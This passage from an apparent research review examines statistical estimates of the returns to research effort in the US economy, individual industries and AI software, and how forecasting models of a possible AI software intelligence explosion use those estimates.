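The standard error of 17.4 comes from dividing one uncertain number by another. In some bootstrap samples β is close to zero, so the ratio becomes enormous, and Erdil and colleagues say that the true standard error is infinite. The problem cases are the 6 of 100 samples with a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. When they excluded these, the median r was 0.251 and the standard error fell to 0.056.

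The small standard error is therefore conditional on research helping at all, and the data provide little evidence that it does. A likelihood-ratio test could not reject λ = 0 (p = 0.13, compared with 0.004 for chess). Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers drove American productivity must have independent reasons for that belief.

Both series mostly just rise, so the 67 annual values count as only about three observations for separating λ from β. The data determine the ratio much more precisely, but only because it is close to one growth rate divided by another. Any other quantity that grew 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014 would give the same naive ratio of 0.27, even if it were unrelated to productivity.

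Measurement problems could push the estimate either way. If higher spending attracts researchers who are less able than those already working, effective input grew more slowly than measured and the true r is higher. If some TFP growth came from moving workers and capital to better uses instead of from new ideas, the true r is lower. TFP estimates can also depend heavily on the accounting. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of TFP growth in China after 1978, one of 3.6% a year and the other near zero. American figures are less disputed, but they too depend on a model of what labour and capital contribute.

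### From computer chips to corn

The economy-wide figure also covers very different industries. Bloom and colleagues estimated β for several of them in the working paper. The last column below shows 1/β, which again assumes λ = 1. The ranges for crops reflect two definitions of research input.

| | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
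| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Cotton, first definition | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Firms, by sales | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Firms, by employment | three decades | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.56 |

Moore's law has by far the highest r. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year, while the research needed to sustain that growth rose 18-fold over four decades, or about 7% a year. Each doubling of research input therefore accompanied about five doublings of chip density. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* reports that crop yields grew only 1.5% a year since 1960, even though research input for those crops rose substantially.

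Ideas can be getting harder to find even where r is high. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have the highest r. Bloom and colleagues explain that demand for better chips drew in so much research that the industry used up its easier ideas quickly, while each doubling of density made further progress only slightly harder. Falling research productivity shows that β is positive, which is compatible with any positive r.

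Some of the other estimates are fragile. With the second definition of research input, research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year and β is negative, so r can't be interpreted in the usual way. The firm-level figures use sales or employment as a stand-in for ideas, and both can grow for other reasons. They also leave out decades in which a firm shrank, on the grounds that innovation wouldn't cause this. Even so, firms varied widely, and research productivity rose in 22% of the 1,712 firms with sales data for two decades.

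### Separate priors for λ and β

Estimating how fast progress would accelerate requires separate values for λ and β, which the economy-wide series can't provide. An analyst could instead take them from the wider literature on research. Neves and Sequeira combined many published estimates in two meta-regressions, which are regressions that use each study's result as a data point. As Erdil and colleagues summarise them, the first (2018) found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, and the second (2020) found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input. In the Jones law, this suggests a small positive β and a λ well below 1.

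Knowing only that β and λ are both small barely constrains r, which is the ratio λ/β. If λ were 0.3, for example, a β of 0.2 would make r 1.5 and a β of 0.6 would make it 0.5. Even if an analyst knew λ and β each to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence and independent errors, r would be known only to within a factor of 2.7.

The first meta-regression also seems to conflict with the economy-wide β of 3 to 5, which implies steeply rising difficulty. Part of the conflict may arise because many studies in this literature count patents instead of measuring TFP, and β depends on the scale used to measure output. An analyst would have to convert the estimates to a measure like compute efficiency before using them as a prior for β in AI software. The second result is easier to transfer because λ doesn't depend on the output scale. But λ depends on how the study measures research input, so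 a value based on spending may be wrong for a count of authors.

### Reasons to start from the economy

The economy-wide estimate avoids the selection problem of the five software fields because TFP covers both fast industries and the many slow ones that nobody would choose as examples of rapid progress. If AI software turns out to be more ordinary than its recent record suggests, a prior based on the economy would keep a forecaster from expecting too much.

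The length of the record also helps, because a field's early years may be misleading. Bloom and colleagues found that for two measures of cancer research, productivity rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. They suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find at first and harder later. Deep learning for vision was only about a decade old when the data series ended, so its r of 1.44 could come from such an early phase.

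A broad measure of research input also leaves out fewer of the people who contribute to progress. When research in one field helps another, an estimate for the second field credits its own researchers with work done elsewhere. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a growth model in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Computer vision gained from faster chips and better programming tools, but the count of vision authors leaves out the people who made them, which could bias r in either direction. A total for the whole economy includes most of these contributors, apart from researchers abroad.

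### Reasons to doubt the transfer

The American data are poor evidence for how strongly research input affects TFP if they hardly show that it has an effect. Erdil and colleagues think their weak result strengthens an earlier criticism that Bloom and co-authors' findings depend on which reasonable measure of input is used. A sceptic can accept that research matters and still doubt that investment in films, music and drug trials, divided by graduates' pay, measures the input that raised productivity.

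Aggregate data can also mislead about individual products and industries. Suppose the number of product lines grows as fast as the number of researchers. Each product then has a constant research team and might improve at a constant rate, even though total research rises and TFP growth stays flat. This possibility is the main reason Bloom and colleagues study individual industries. They found that research productivity fell within industries as well, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. But their values of r for industries range from below 0.2 to about 5, so the aggregate figure is a poor guide to any particular industry.

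Aggregate TFP growth weights each industry by its size. A hypothetical industry that makes up 1% of the economy and becomes 35% more efficient each year would add only about a third of a percentage point to TFP growth. The aggregate therefore mainly reflects large, slow-moving industries. AI software is a small, fast-moving field, more like chips than the average American business.

A given value of r also has different consequences in the two settings. For AI software on fixed hardware, growth accelerates if r exceeds 1. Erdil and colleagues show that in a simple model where research input grows with an economy's capital stock, growth accelerates if r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1. If that exponent is about a third, r only has to exceed about two-thirds. The economy-wide estimates are below both thresholds, but an analyst who applies them to AI has to assume that TFP and compute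 efficiency are comparable units.

Epoch AI uses the economy-wide figures as a contrast to software rather than as a prior, saying that returns in other domains might be substantially lower. An analyst who uses the figures as a prior instead treats that gap as a reason to distrust the software estimates. The analyst's conclusion depends on how similar they expect AI research to be to American research in general.

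### Computer vision with a prior centred on 0.32

The transfer spread, ω (omega), expresses that expectation as a number. It is the standard deviation, in ln r, that the analyst allows between the economy-wide value and the value for AI. The prior is

ln r ~ Normal(ln 0.32, ω²)

With ω = 0.25, the analyst is 95% sure that r for AI lies between 0.20 and 0.52. With ω = 1, the range is 0.05 to 2.3.

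The calculations from here on are illustrations based on the published estimates, not published results. They treat the vision estimate of 1.44 as a measurement of ln r with value 0.36 and standard error 0.33. That estimate already includes the wide prior of Erdil and colleagues, but removing it would change little. The posterior mean of ln r is a weighted average:

((ln 0.32)/ω² + 0.36/0.33²) / (1/ω² + 1/0.33²)

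| ω | Chance that r > 1 before the vision data | Median r afterwards | 90% interval afterwards | Chance that r > 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | under 0.001% | 0.55 | 0.40–0.77 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.58–1.4 | 37% |
| 0.58 | 2.5% | 1.00 | 0.62–1.6 | 50% |
| 1 | 13% | 1.24 | 0.74–2.1 | 76% |
| 2 | 28% | 1.38 | 0.81–2.4 | 84% |

The posterior median of r crosses 1 near ω = 0.58. That prior is strongly sceptical, giving r only a 2.5% chance of exceeding 1, but updating on a single growth rate from computer vision raises that chance to about 50%. After the same update, an analyst would expect progress to fade if ω were slightly smaller and to accelerate if it were slightly larger.

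The prior's exact centre matters less than ω. Centring the prior on 0.25 moves the crossing point only to about 0.64. For small ω, whether the analyst treats the economy-wide figure as exact matters more. The re-estimate's standard error of 0.056 is about 0.22 in ln r. If we add this error to ω = 0.25 and keep the centre at 0.32, the median rises from 0.55 to 0.69 and the chance that r exceeds 1 rises from 0.2% to about 6%.

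The error in the vision data has an even larger effect. The published interval for r leaves out the uncertainty in the doubling time. Including it raises the standard error of ln r from 0.33 to about 0.60. The chance that r exceeds 1 when ω = 1 then falls from 76% to 47%, and the crossing point moves from 0.58 to about 1.06. We therefore can't judge whether a value of ω is good for forecasting without knowing how reliable the AI measurement is.

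### What could justify a value of ω

The industry estimates give some idea of how far a single field's r can be from the economy-wide value. Across chips, the four crops (with the first definition of research input) and firms measured by sales, the root-mean-square distance in ln r is 1.34, or 0.75 without chips. Large gaps count heavily in this measure. With the original standard error of 0.33, the chance that vision's r exceeds 1 is 66% if ω = 0.75 and 81% if ω = 1.34.

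Chips also show how strongly a narrow prior can pull the estimate for an unusual field towards the prior's mean. Suppose an analyst had estimated r for chips at 5, with the same standard error as for vision, and combined it with a prior centred on 0.32. The combined estimate would have been 0.88 with ω = 0.25 and 3.8 with ω = 1. Someone who thought AI could be as unusual as chips would have no reason to choose an ω as low as 0.25.

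The industry distances are a rough guide. They include measurement error, which makes the differences between industries look larger than they are. The four crops are also too similar to count as independent cases. Finally, the distances compare different kinds of output, so some of the distance between chips and the economy may come from counting transistors instead of measuring their economic value.

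The vision estimate provides some evidence about ω. When we include the uncertainty in the doubling time, the vision data are about 3.5 times less probable with ω = 0.25 than with ω = 1. Without that uncertainty, the ratio is about 100, and the prior with ω = 0.25 is 3.6 standard deviations from the estimate. Even then, the data are about equally probable under ω = 1 and ω = 2. One growth rate can be evidence against a very narrow prior, but it isn't enough to determine ω.

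An analyst who looked at this comparison and then chose ω = 1 would also be making the "double update" that Erdil and colleagues warn against. They recommend starting from a weak prior and adding outside evidence explicitly in the inference. Here, the analyst would start with a wide prior on r, enter the economy-wide estimate as a data point with its own standard error, and allow for a further difference of size ω between the economy and AI. An analyst who is unsure about ω would give it a prior too, as with τ in the hierarchical model.

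With normal distributions, this gives almost the same answer as a prior centred on the economy from the start, but it lets other people see the assumptions. A reader who thinks the link between research and TFP is too weak can remove the economy-wide evidence or widen ω and see how the result changes. If the analyst only states a prior centred on 0.32, a reader can't tell how much of its width comes from error in the American data and how much from differences between AI and the rest of the economy.

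### The economy as a sixth group

Another way to use the American data is to enter the economy in the hierarchical model alongside the five software fields. Its y is ln 0.251 = −1.38 and its s is 0.056/0.251 = 0.22. The method is the same as before. If τ were zero, the weighted sum of squared distances from the average would be about 5. It is actually 38.7, compared with 8.7 for the five software fields alone, so

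τ² = (38.7 − 5)/46.5 ≈ 0.73, and τ ≈ 0.85

| | Five software fields | With the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Between-field spread τ | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Average r | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| 90% range for a new field | 0.59–3.1 | 0.22–4.8 |
| Chance that a new field's r > 1 | 73% | 51% |
| Chance that a new field's r > 3 | 6% | 13% |
| Computer vision after pooling | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| SAT solvers after pooling | 2.01 | 2.55 |

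Adding the US economy, which has the lowest r in the set, reduces the average. But it also doubles the chance that a new field's r exceeds 3, and it raises the estimate for SAT solvers. The economy's r is so far from those of the software fields that the model's estimate of τ, the variation between fields, increases. With a larger τ, the model shrinks each field's estimate less towards the average, so the estimate for SAT solvers moves back up towards the high value estimated from their own data.

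We can separate the two effects by adding the economy but holding τ at 0.43. The average falls to 0.90, the range for a new field becomes 0.40 to 2.0, and the estimate for vision falls from 1.41 to 1.21. When the model re-estimates τ instead, the estimate for vision falls only to 1.38, because the larger spread cancels most of the decrease.

This explains why the sixth-group model's answer differs so much from that of a prior with ω = 0.25. With the prior, the analyst fixes in advance how far AI can plausibly be from the economy, and so treats a large gap mainly as error in the AI data. In the hierarchical model, the same gap increases the estimated spread. The prior is also centred on the economy alone, whereas the hierarchical average includes the five software fields and gives the economy only 20% of the weight.

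If the economy and AI are both draws from a distribution with standard deviation τ, the difference between them has standard deviation ω = √2 × τ. A τ of 0.85 therefore gives an ω of about 1.2, which puts vision's r near 1.29 in the earlier calculation. A τ of 0.43, the spread among the software fields alone, gives an ω of about 0.6, very close to the value at which the median crosses 1.

It is doubtful that the economy belongs in this group. Based on the five-field results, an r of 0.25 for a new field would be about three standard deviations below the prediction. That could mean that software fields vary more than they seem to, or that the economy isn't the same kind of thing. The τ of 0.85 assumes the first explanation. If the second is correct, this τ combines the variation among software fields with the difference between software and everything else, which makes forecasts for a new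 software field too vague.

The economy's research spending and output both include software, so the economy isn't a separate field in the way that chess is. A better design would replace the economy with its component industries, such as chips and corn, each as its own group. That design would need a standard error for each industry's β, but Bloom and colleagues report only the values of β.

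## Language models, the field of most interest

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are the most likely candidates to automate AI research, but none of the five software fields covers them. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models directly, using two methods that differ mainly in how they measure research input. Their estimate was above 1 with one method and slightly below 1 with the other.

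### Counting papers

The first method repeats the one-observation procedure that Erdil and colleagues used for vision and reinforcement learning. For research input, Ho and Whitfill count the papers in OpenAlex labelled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They count papers instead of authors because some researchers produce more than others. For efficiency, they have a single growth rate, a roughly threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance.

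Ho and Whitfill report a median r for language models that is above 1 and higher than their medians for vision and reinforcement learning. They say the 90% interval is also above 1. They add that dividing all their estimates by three would put every one below 1, so the median for language models must be below 3. They also note that earlier estimates of the returns to research put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They call this unrealistic and attribute it to limited data, but hope that the ratio λ/β is still reasonably reliable.

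Most of this result comes from the naive ratio, which is above 1 as long as the number of papers grows less than threefold a year.

### Counting OpenAI's staff and compute

Papers miss much of the work of training models, so the second method measures what one leading company, OpenAI, put into research from 2022 to 2025. It assumes steady growth and divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of a combined input:

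r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

| Term | Meaning | Value | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_A | Growth rate of training efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0-fold |
| g_K | Growth rate of compute | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
| g_L | Growth rate of staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| ε | Percentage gain in research input from 1% more compute | 0.67 | – |

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The denominator is a weighted average of the growth rates of compute and staff. To find the weight ε, Ho and Whitfill assume that markets are competitive. A company that spends its money well then divides its research budget so that an extra dollar helps equally whether it goes to compute or staff, which makes ε equal to compute's share of the budget. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59%. Counting only research staff, and adding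 their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75%. The value of 0.67 is the average of these two shares.

The weight given to compute hardly affects r, which is 0.99 if compute's share is 59% and 0.93 if it is 75%. Which inputs are counted matters more. With the same efficiency figure, counting only OpenAI's staff would give an r of 1.29, and counting only its compute would give 0.85. Tadepalli gets 1.07 partly by counting only staff. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 0.92 by the growth in Ho and Whitfill's combined input would give 0.80.

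The compute figure comes from OpenAI's spending, which may understate the growth in computing power because chips get cheaper. If the price of compute fell 25% a year and the figure of 1.3 isn't adjusted for this, r would be 0.82.

Accounting for spillovers from other researchers pushes the estimate the other way. OpenAI uses ideas from universities, and language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network and owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute grow more slowly in universities than in companies, so a broader measure of input would probably give a higher r. If outside research grew at a rate of 0.5 a year, giving it a weight of only 8% in the total would raise r to 1.

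But a higher r of this kind doesn't make acceleration at OpenAI more likely. Suppose outside research has a weight of 50%, which gives an r of 1.33. If OpenAI automates its own research and outsiders don't automate theirs, only half of the total input speeds up. Even without a compute bottleneck, the number to compare with 1 is 0.5 × 1.33, or 0.67.

### The compute adjustment

The same reasoning applies to compute. Ho and Whitfill combine the two inputs in a Cobb–Douglas function, the standard economic formula in which each input has a fixed percentage effect:

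F = K^ε L^(1−ε)

K is research compute and L is research labour. Once AI systems do the research, L grows in proportion to efficiency A, while K stays fixed. F is then proportional to A^(1−ε), and the Jones law becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) ∝ A^(λ(1−ε) − β)

Growth speeds up only if (1 − ε) × λ/β is above 1. For OpenAI, this number is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. It depends heavily on the weight ε, falling from 0.40 with a compute share of 59% to 0.23 with a share of 75%.

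The Cobb–Douglas formula is also a borderline case. Whitfill and Wu show that if labour can replace compute any more easily than the formula assumes, the penalty eventually disappears and the condition returns to r > 1. If it can do so any less easily, progress speeds up only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

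Their data don't settle which case applies. They measure substitution as the percentage rise in a company's compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Any value above 1 means labour can readily replace compute. Using 27 yearly observations from four companies, they estimate 2.58 in their baseline version. In the version where experiments must grow with the largest models, they estimate −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies labour can't replace compute at all.

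Both results rely on the coarse assumption that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. Whitfill and Wu took that fraction from a press report about OpenAI's compute in 2024. In the second version, the number of large experiments a company can run is the ratio of research compute to training compute, so the assumption holds that number constant. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

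The adjustment may be too harsh, because more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If the number of experiments grows in proportion to A, both inputs grow together and the condition is r > 1 again. But this argument fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest training runs. Companies would then use the efficiency gains to build more capable models, and each experiment would need as much physical compute as before. So the size of the adjustment depends largely on whether the results of small experiments hold for large models.

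### How fast the software improves

Ho now thinks the threefold growth figure is too low. His best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The guess covers all training, including the later stages that turn a basic model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

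The newsletter also lists earlier estimates. Ho and colleagues (2024) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) both found about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) found sixfold with their main method, and Scher (2025) found a median of sixteenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a simpler measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model. That time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

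The next table applies each rate to the growth of OpenAI's inputs.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | r | r × (1 − ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1.56 | 0.51 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| Scher | 16-fold | 2.41 | 0.79 |

The estimate of r passes 1 at an efficiency gain of 3.2-fold a year, so the original figure of threefold was just below the threshold. With the compute adjustment, r passes 1 only at a gain of about 33-fold a year. Ho's new rate doubles r with these inputs, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. That is less than the "several-fold" increase Ho writes that it should produce.

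All these rates are uncertain. Ho says that one of his papers assumed that every company has equally good software at any given time. He also reports Whitfill's objection that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper estimated. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, but price depends on hardware costs and profit margins as well as software.

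The assumption of constant progress is questionable too. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and cautions that it may be limited to tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Capabilities also depend on compute, so a faster rise in scores doesn't prove that software efficiency improved faster.

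If efficiency did speed up, there are at least two possible explanations. Progress may have started below its long-run rate, in which case the average growth rate understates r. Or reasoning models may have made new easy gains available, in which case growth will slow as researchers use them up. Even without such a break, the estimate of r depends on the starting rate. In the noise-free relation used for the sparse fields, with three years of data, threefold progress and β = 1, r is 0.66 if progress started at three times its long-run rate and 1.27 if it started at a third of that rate.

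Another problem is that efficiency can rise without new ideas. Ho describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues) that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. The extra fourfold gain came entirely from using more compute.

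The estimates of r are based on the assumption that such gains came from research effort, so they are too high to the extent that past progress came from larger training runs. Those gains would stop if the stock of compute were fixed. Despite his faster estimate of progress, Ho concludes that a software explosion is less likely than he previously thought, but he doesn't rule it out.

Better training data may account for much of the rest. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. This counts as a large efficiency gain, but somebody had to train the larger model first, so distillation would be of limited use to a company trying to surpass its own best model. Spending on data is also a research input, but neither of Ho and Whitfill's measures includes it.

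### Why a prior on r can't correct the input

An informative prior can keep a noisy estimate from being too extreme, but it can't fix a wrong measure of research input. If measured input grows k times as fast as true input, the naive ratio gives r/k instead of r, and a prior on r contains no information about k.

Suppose two analysts use the five-field prediction for a new field as their prior, with an average r of 1.36 and a standard deviation of 0.51 in ln r. One measures OpenAI's staff and estimates r at 1.29, and the other measures its compute and gets 0.85. If both estimates have a standard error of 0.33, like the one for vision, the prior moves them to 1.31 and 0.97, still on opposite sides of 1. If more precise efficiency data cut the standard error to 0.1, the results would be further apart, at 1.30 and 0.86.

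The analysts could add a prior on k, which would at least widen their intervals to reflect uncertainty about k. But to move the estimate in the right direction, they would need evidence about k, such as the share of OpenAI's progress that depends on compute or on outside ideas.

### Whether the other software fields help

Both versions of the language-model estimate fall within the range of 0.59 to 3.1 that the five-field model predicts for a new field. This is weak support for pooling, because a range that wide would have included almost any plausible result. With OpenAI's inputs, the uncertainty in Ho's rate of progress, which runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, is enough by itself to give an r anywhere from 0.60 to 3.4.

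If that interval captures all the uncertainty in the language-model data, the standard error of ln r is about 0.68. Combining the data with the five-field prediction under this assumption shows what pooling would add.

| | Median r | Chance that r > 1 | Chance that r > 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year, language models alone | 0.95 | 47% | 5% |
| 3-fold a year, pooled | 1.20 | 67% | 1% |
| 10-fold a year, language models alone | 2.00 | 85% | 27% |
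| 10-fold a year, pooled | 1.57 | 86% | 6% |

With tenfold progress, pooling hardly changes the chance that r exceeds 1, but it makes an r above 3 look much less likely. That matters if compute bottlenecks raise the threshold to 3. The result depends on the assumed spread between fields, τ. With τ = 1 instead of 0.43, the pooled chance of an r above 3 is 20%.

With threefold progress, pooling raises the odds that r > 1 from even to two to one. This shift deserves little trust, because the estimates for four of the five fields use author counts as the input, while the OpenAI figure also includes compute. Including fast-growing compute would probably lower those four estimates too. The paper count is a closer match to the input used for the other fields, but Ho and Whitfill estimated r from it with the same prior on the starting rate that they used for the four sparse fields, so pooling it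 with them would count that prior yet again.

### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of existing records will add little, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. In historical data, compute, staff, training data and algorithms all improved together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. An experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed.

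They propose measuring what share of software progress comes from better data, since a large share would make them less confident in an explosion. They also suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. A third kind of experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they do, the compute penalty is smaller.

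The Transformer experiments show that this approach can change the debate with modest compute, but its main weakness is that it relies on extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues used training runs of at most 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23, a hundred thousand times larger. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing at the frontier would require enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

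One objection is that ordinary machine-learning research already produces much of this evidence. Another is that knowing r is of limited use if AI can't do all the research tasks, so researchers should study what stops it, such as its need for many examples or its difficulty in learning on the job.

Randomised budgets also can't measure r by themselves. They would show how progress responds to compute at today's level of efficiency, but β describes how difficulty rises as efficiency doubles repeatedly. An experiment lasting a few months would capture little of that rise, so an analyst would still need the historical growth rates to estimate β. And an experiment with a few dozen researchers wouldn't test whether the Jones law holds for millions of automated ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report that the difficulty of dividing up and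 recombining so much work could cap progress even after full automation.

A cheaper option is to ask AI companies for better records. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls on them to publish how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first two would replace the weakest numbers in the OpenAI calculation. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that the first is especially valuable. Software progress accelerates by itself in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. But company records would be observational, so they couldn't show what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed.

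## How forecasting models turn these estimates into assumptions

People who model AI progress need a value for r before anyone has the company records to estimate it precisely. They take the published estimates, convert them to the units of their own model, and fill in what the data leave out. Some of these steps change r by more than the statistical error in the original estimate.

### One figure for all software

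*GATE* simulates investment, automation and growth in an economy adopting AI. It models software with the Jones law and measures efficiency as the number of "effective" operations that one real operation is worth. It gets its β of 0.32 by dividing an assumed λ of 0.4 by returns of 1.25, which it takes from the field estimates.

The tenfold range allowed for β has a large effect on r. If the range is centred on 0.32 on a log scale, r falls from 4 to 0.4 as β rises from 0.10 to 1.0. Users can change the parameters in an online version of the model, so they can choose returns above or below 1.

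*GATE* also measures research input in dollars invested, while most of the field estimates count authors. If the logarithm of spending grew 1.5 times as fast as the logarithm of the number of authors, returns of 1.25 with authors as the input would be 0.83 with dollars as the input. A value below 1 wouldn't rule out acceleration in this model, though, because a growing economy can also buy more chips and fund more research.

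### Forethought's five adjustments

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, covers a narrower case, in which AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of compute. It starts from the vision estimate of about 1.4 and adjusts it to fit its own definition of software progress, in which software doubles when the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI.

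| Reason for the adjustment | Factor | r afterwards | Evidence for its size | Final r without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, studies of human productivity 2.5 | 0.60 |
| AI also improves after its initial training | 1.45 | 4 | Judgment | 0.83 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 0.75 | 3 | Arguments for a large and a small effect | 1.6 |
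| Researchers stop getting larger machines to design for | 9/16 | 1.7 | Two doubling times for image classification, 9 and 16 months | 2.1 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 | A guess at the limits, combined with the measured pace of progress | 1.7 |

The last column is calculated from the factors. Forethought describes the final step as subtracting 0.5. It assumes that software can still improve by about ten orders of magnitude, that r falls linearly to zero over that distance, and that progress up to 2030 uses up three of the ten.

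Together, the two upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9 and the three downward ones multiply it by 0.3, so the result is close to the starting value. But leaving out either upward adjustment would put the central value below 1.

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimated doubling times, nine months and 16 months, but the gap between them may not measure what the adjustment is meant to capture. Forethought attributes the gap to the growing scale of hardware, because the 16-month estimate holds performance fixed at one level. However, the nine-month estimate is so uncertain that the gap could be statistical noise.

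The factor of 0.75 looks mild beside another of Forethought's assumptions, that research labour and experimental compute each account for half of software progress. The vision estimate credits researchers with all the progress, including whatever growing compute contributed. To remove that contribution, we would multiply by

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 g_K/g_L)

where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of experimental compute and of the number of researchers. If the two grew equally fast, the factor would be 0.5 and the final r would be 0.8. A factor of 0.75 implies that useful compute grew only a third as fast as the number of researchers. Forethought has an argument for slow growth: the most important experiments are about as big as the largest training runs, and companies can't run many more of those than before. But this argument doesn't give a figure of one-third.

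Forethought estimates r at 1.2 and uses a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three in each direction. The vision estimate has a standard error of 0.33 in ln r. If all the errors are independent, this range allows a standard error of about 0.24 for each adjustment, which means 95% confidence that each is right to within a factor of 1.6. That seems too confident for the effect of later improvements, which is based only on judgment.

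The simulation has three other inputs:

- **The initial speed-up.** Forethought supposes that 30 AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, replace every researcher. Four ways of estimating the effect on software progress, including a survey of five researchers, gave speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. The simulation uses 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.
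- **The distance to the limits of software.** The range is 6 to 16 powers of ten. It starts from a comparison between AI training and a human lifetime of learning, then adds guesses about how far learning could improve beyond the human brain.
- **The response of progress to extra research labour.** This quantity, p, is λ multiplied by labour's share of research input. Its range is 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3.

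In about 60% of simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates happens within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth does. At the median values, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Each doubling then takes 97% as long as the one before, and r drops below 1 after software has completed a sixth of the doublings needed to reach its limits.

### The same r at three speeds

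Chan and colleagues get much faster acceleration from a similar r. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, whose central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21, respectively, but they calculate speed using only the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Averaging gives the very noisy reinforcement learning estimate as much weight as the other two.

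The starting pace, one doubling every four and a half months, also comes from published estimates. The other inputs are assumptions, including full automation, constant exponents and no bottlenecks from compute or data.

Under these assumptions, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Since β = λ/r, we can also write this as

2^(−λ(1 − 1/r))

For a given r above 1, a larger λ therefore means faster acceleration. The table keeps r at about 1.4 and changes λ.

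| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 92% | 53 months | 560-million-fold |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 4 | 2.86 | 45% | 7 months | 7.5-fold |

We can't tell from a record of steady growth which row is right. With r = 1.4, efficiency doubles 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. If λ is 0.4, the extra researchers multiply the growth rate by 1.32 and the greater difficulty divides it by 1.32. If λ is 4, both factors are 16. The growth rate stays the same in both cases, so the two histories look identical.

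A sudden change in research input would distinguish between these values of λ. If the number of researchers doubled overnight, progress would immediately become 1.32 times as fast with λ = 0.4, 2.64 times as fast with λ = 1.40 and 16 times as fast with λ = 4. The published vision data contain no such event, and the 90% interval for λ in vision, 0.29 to 6.02, includes all three values.

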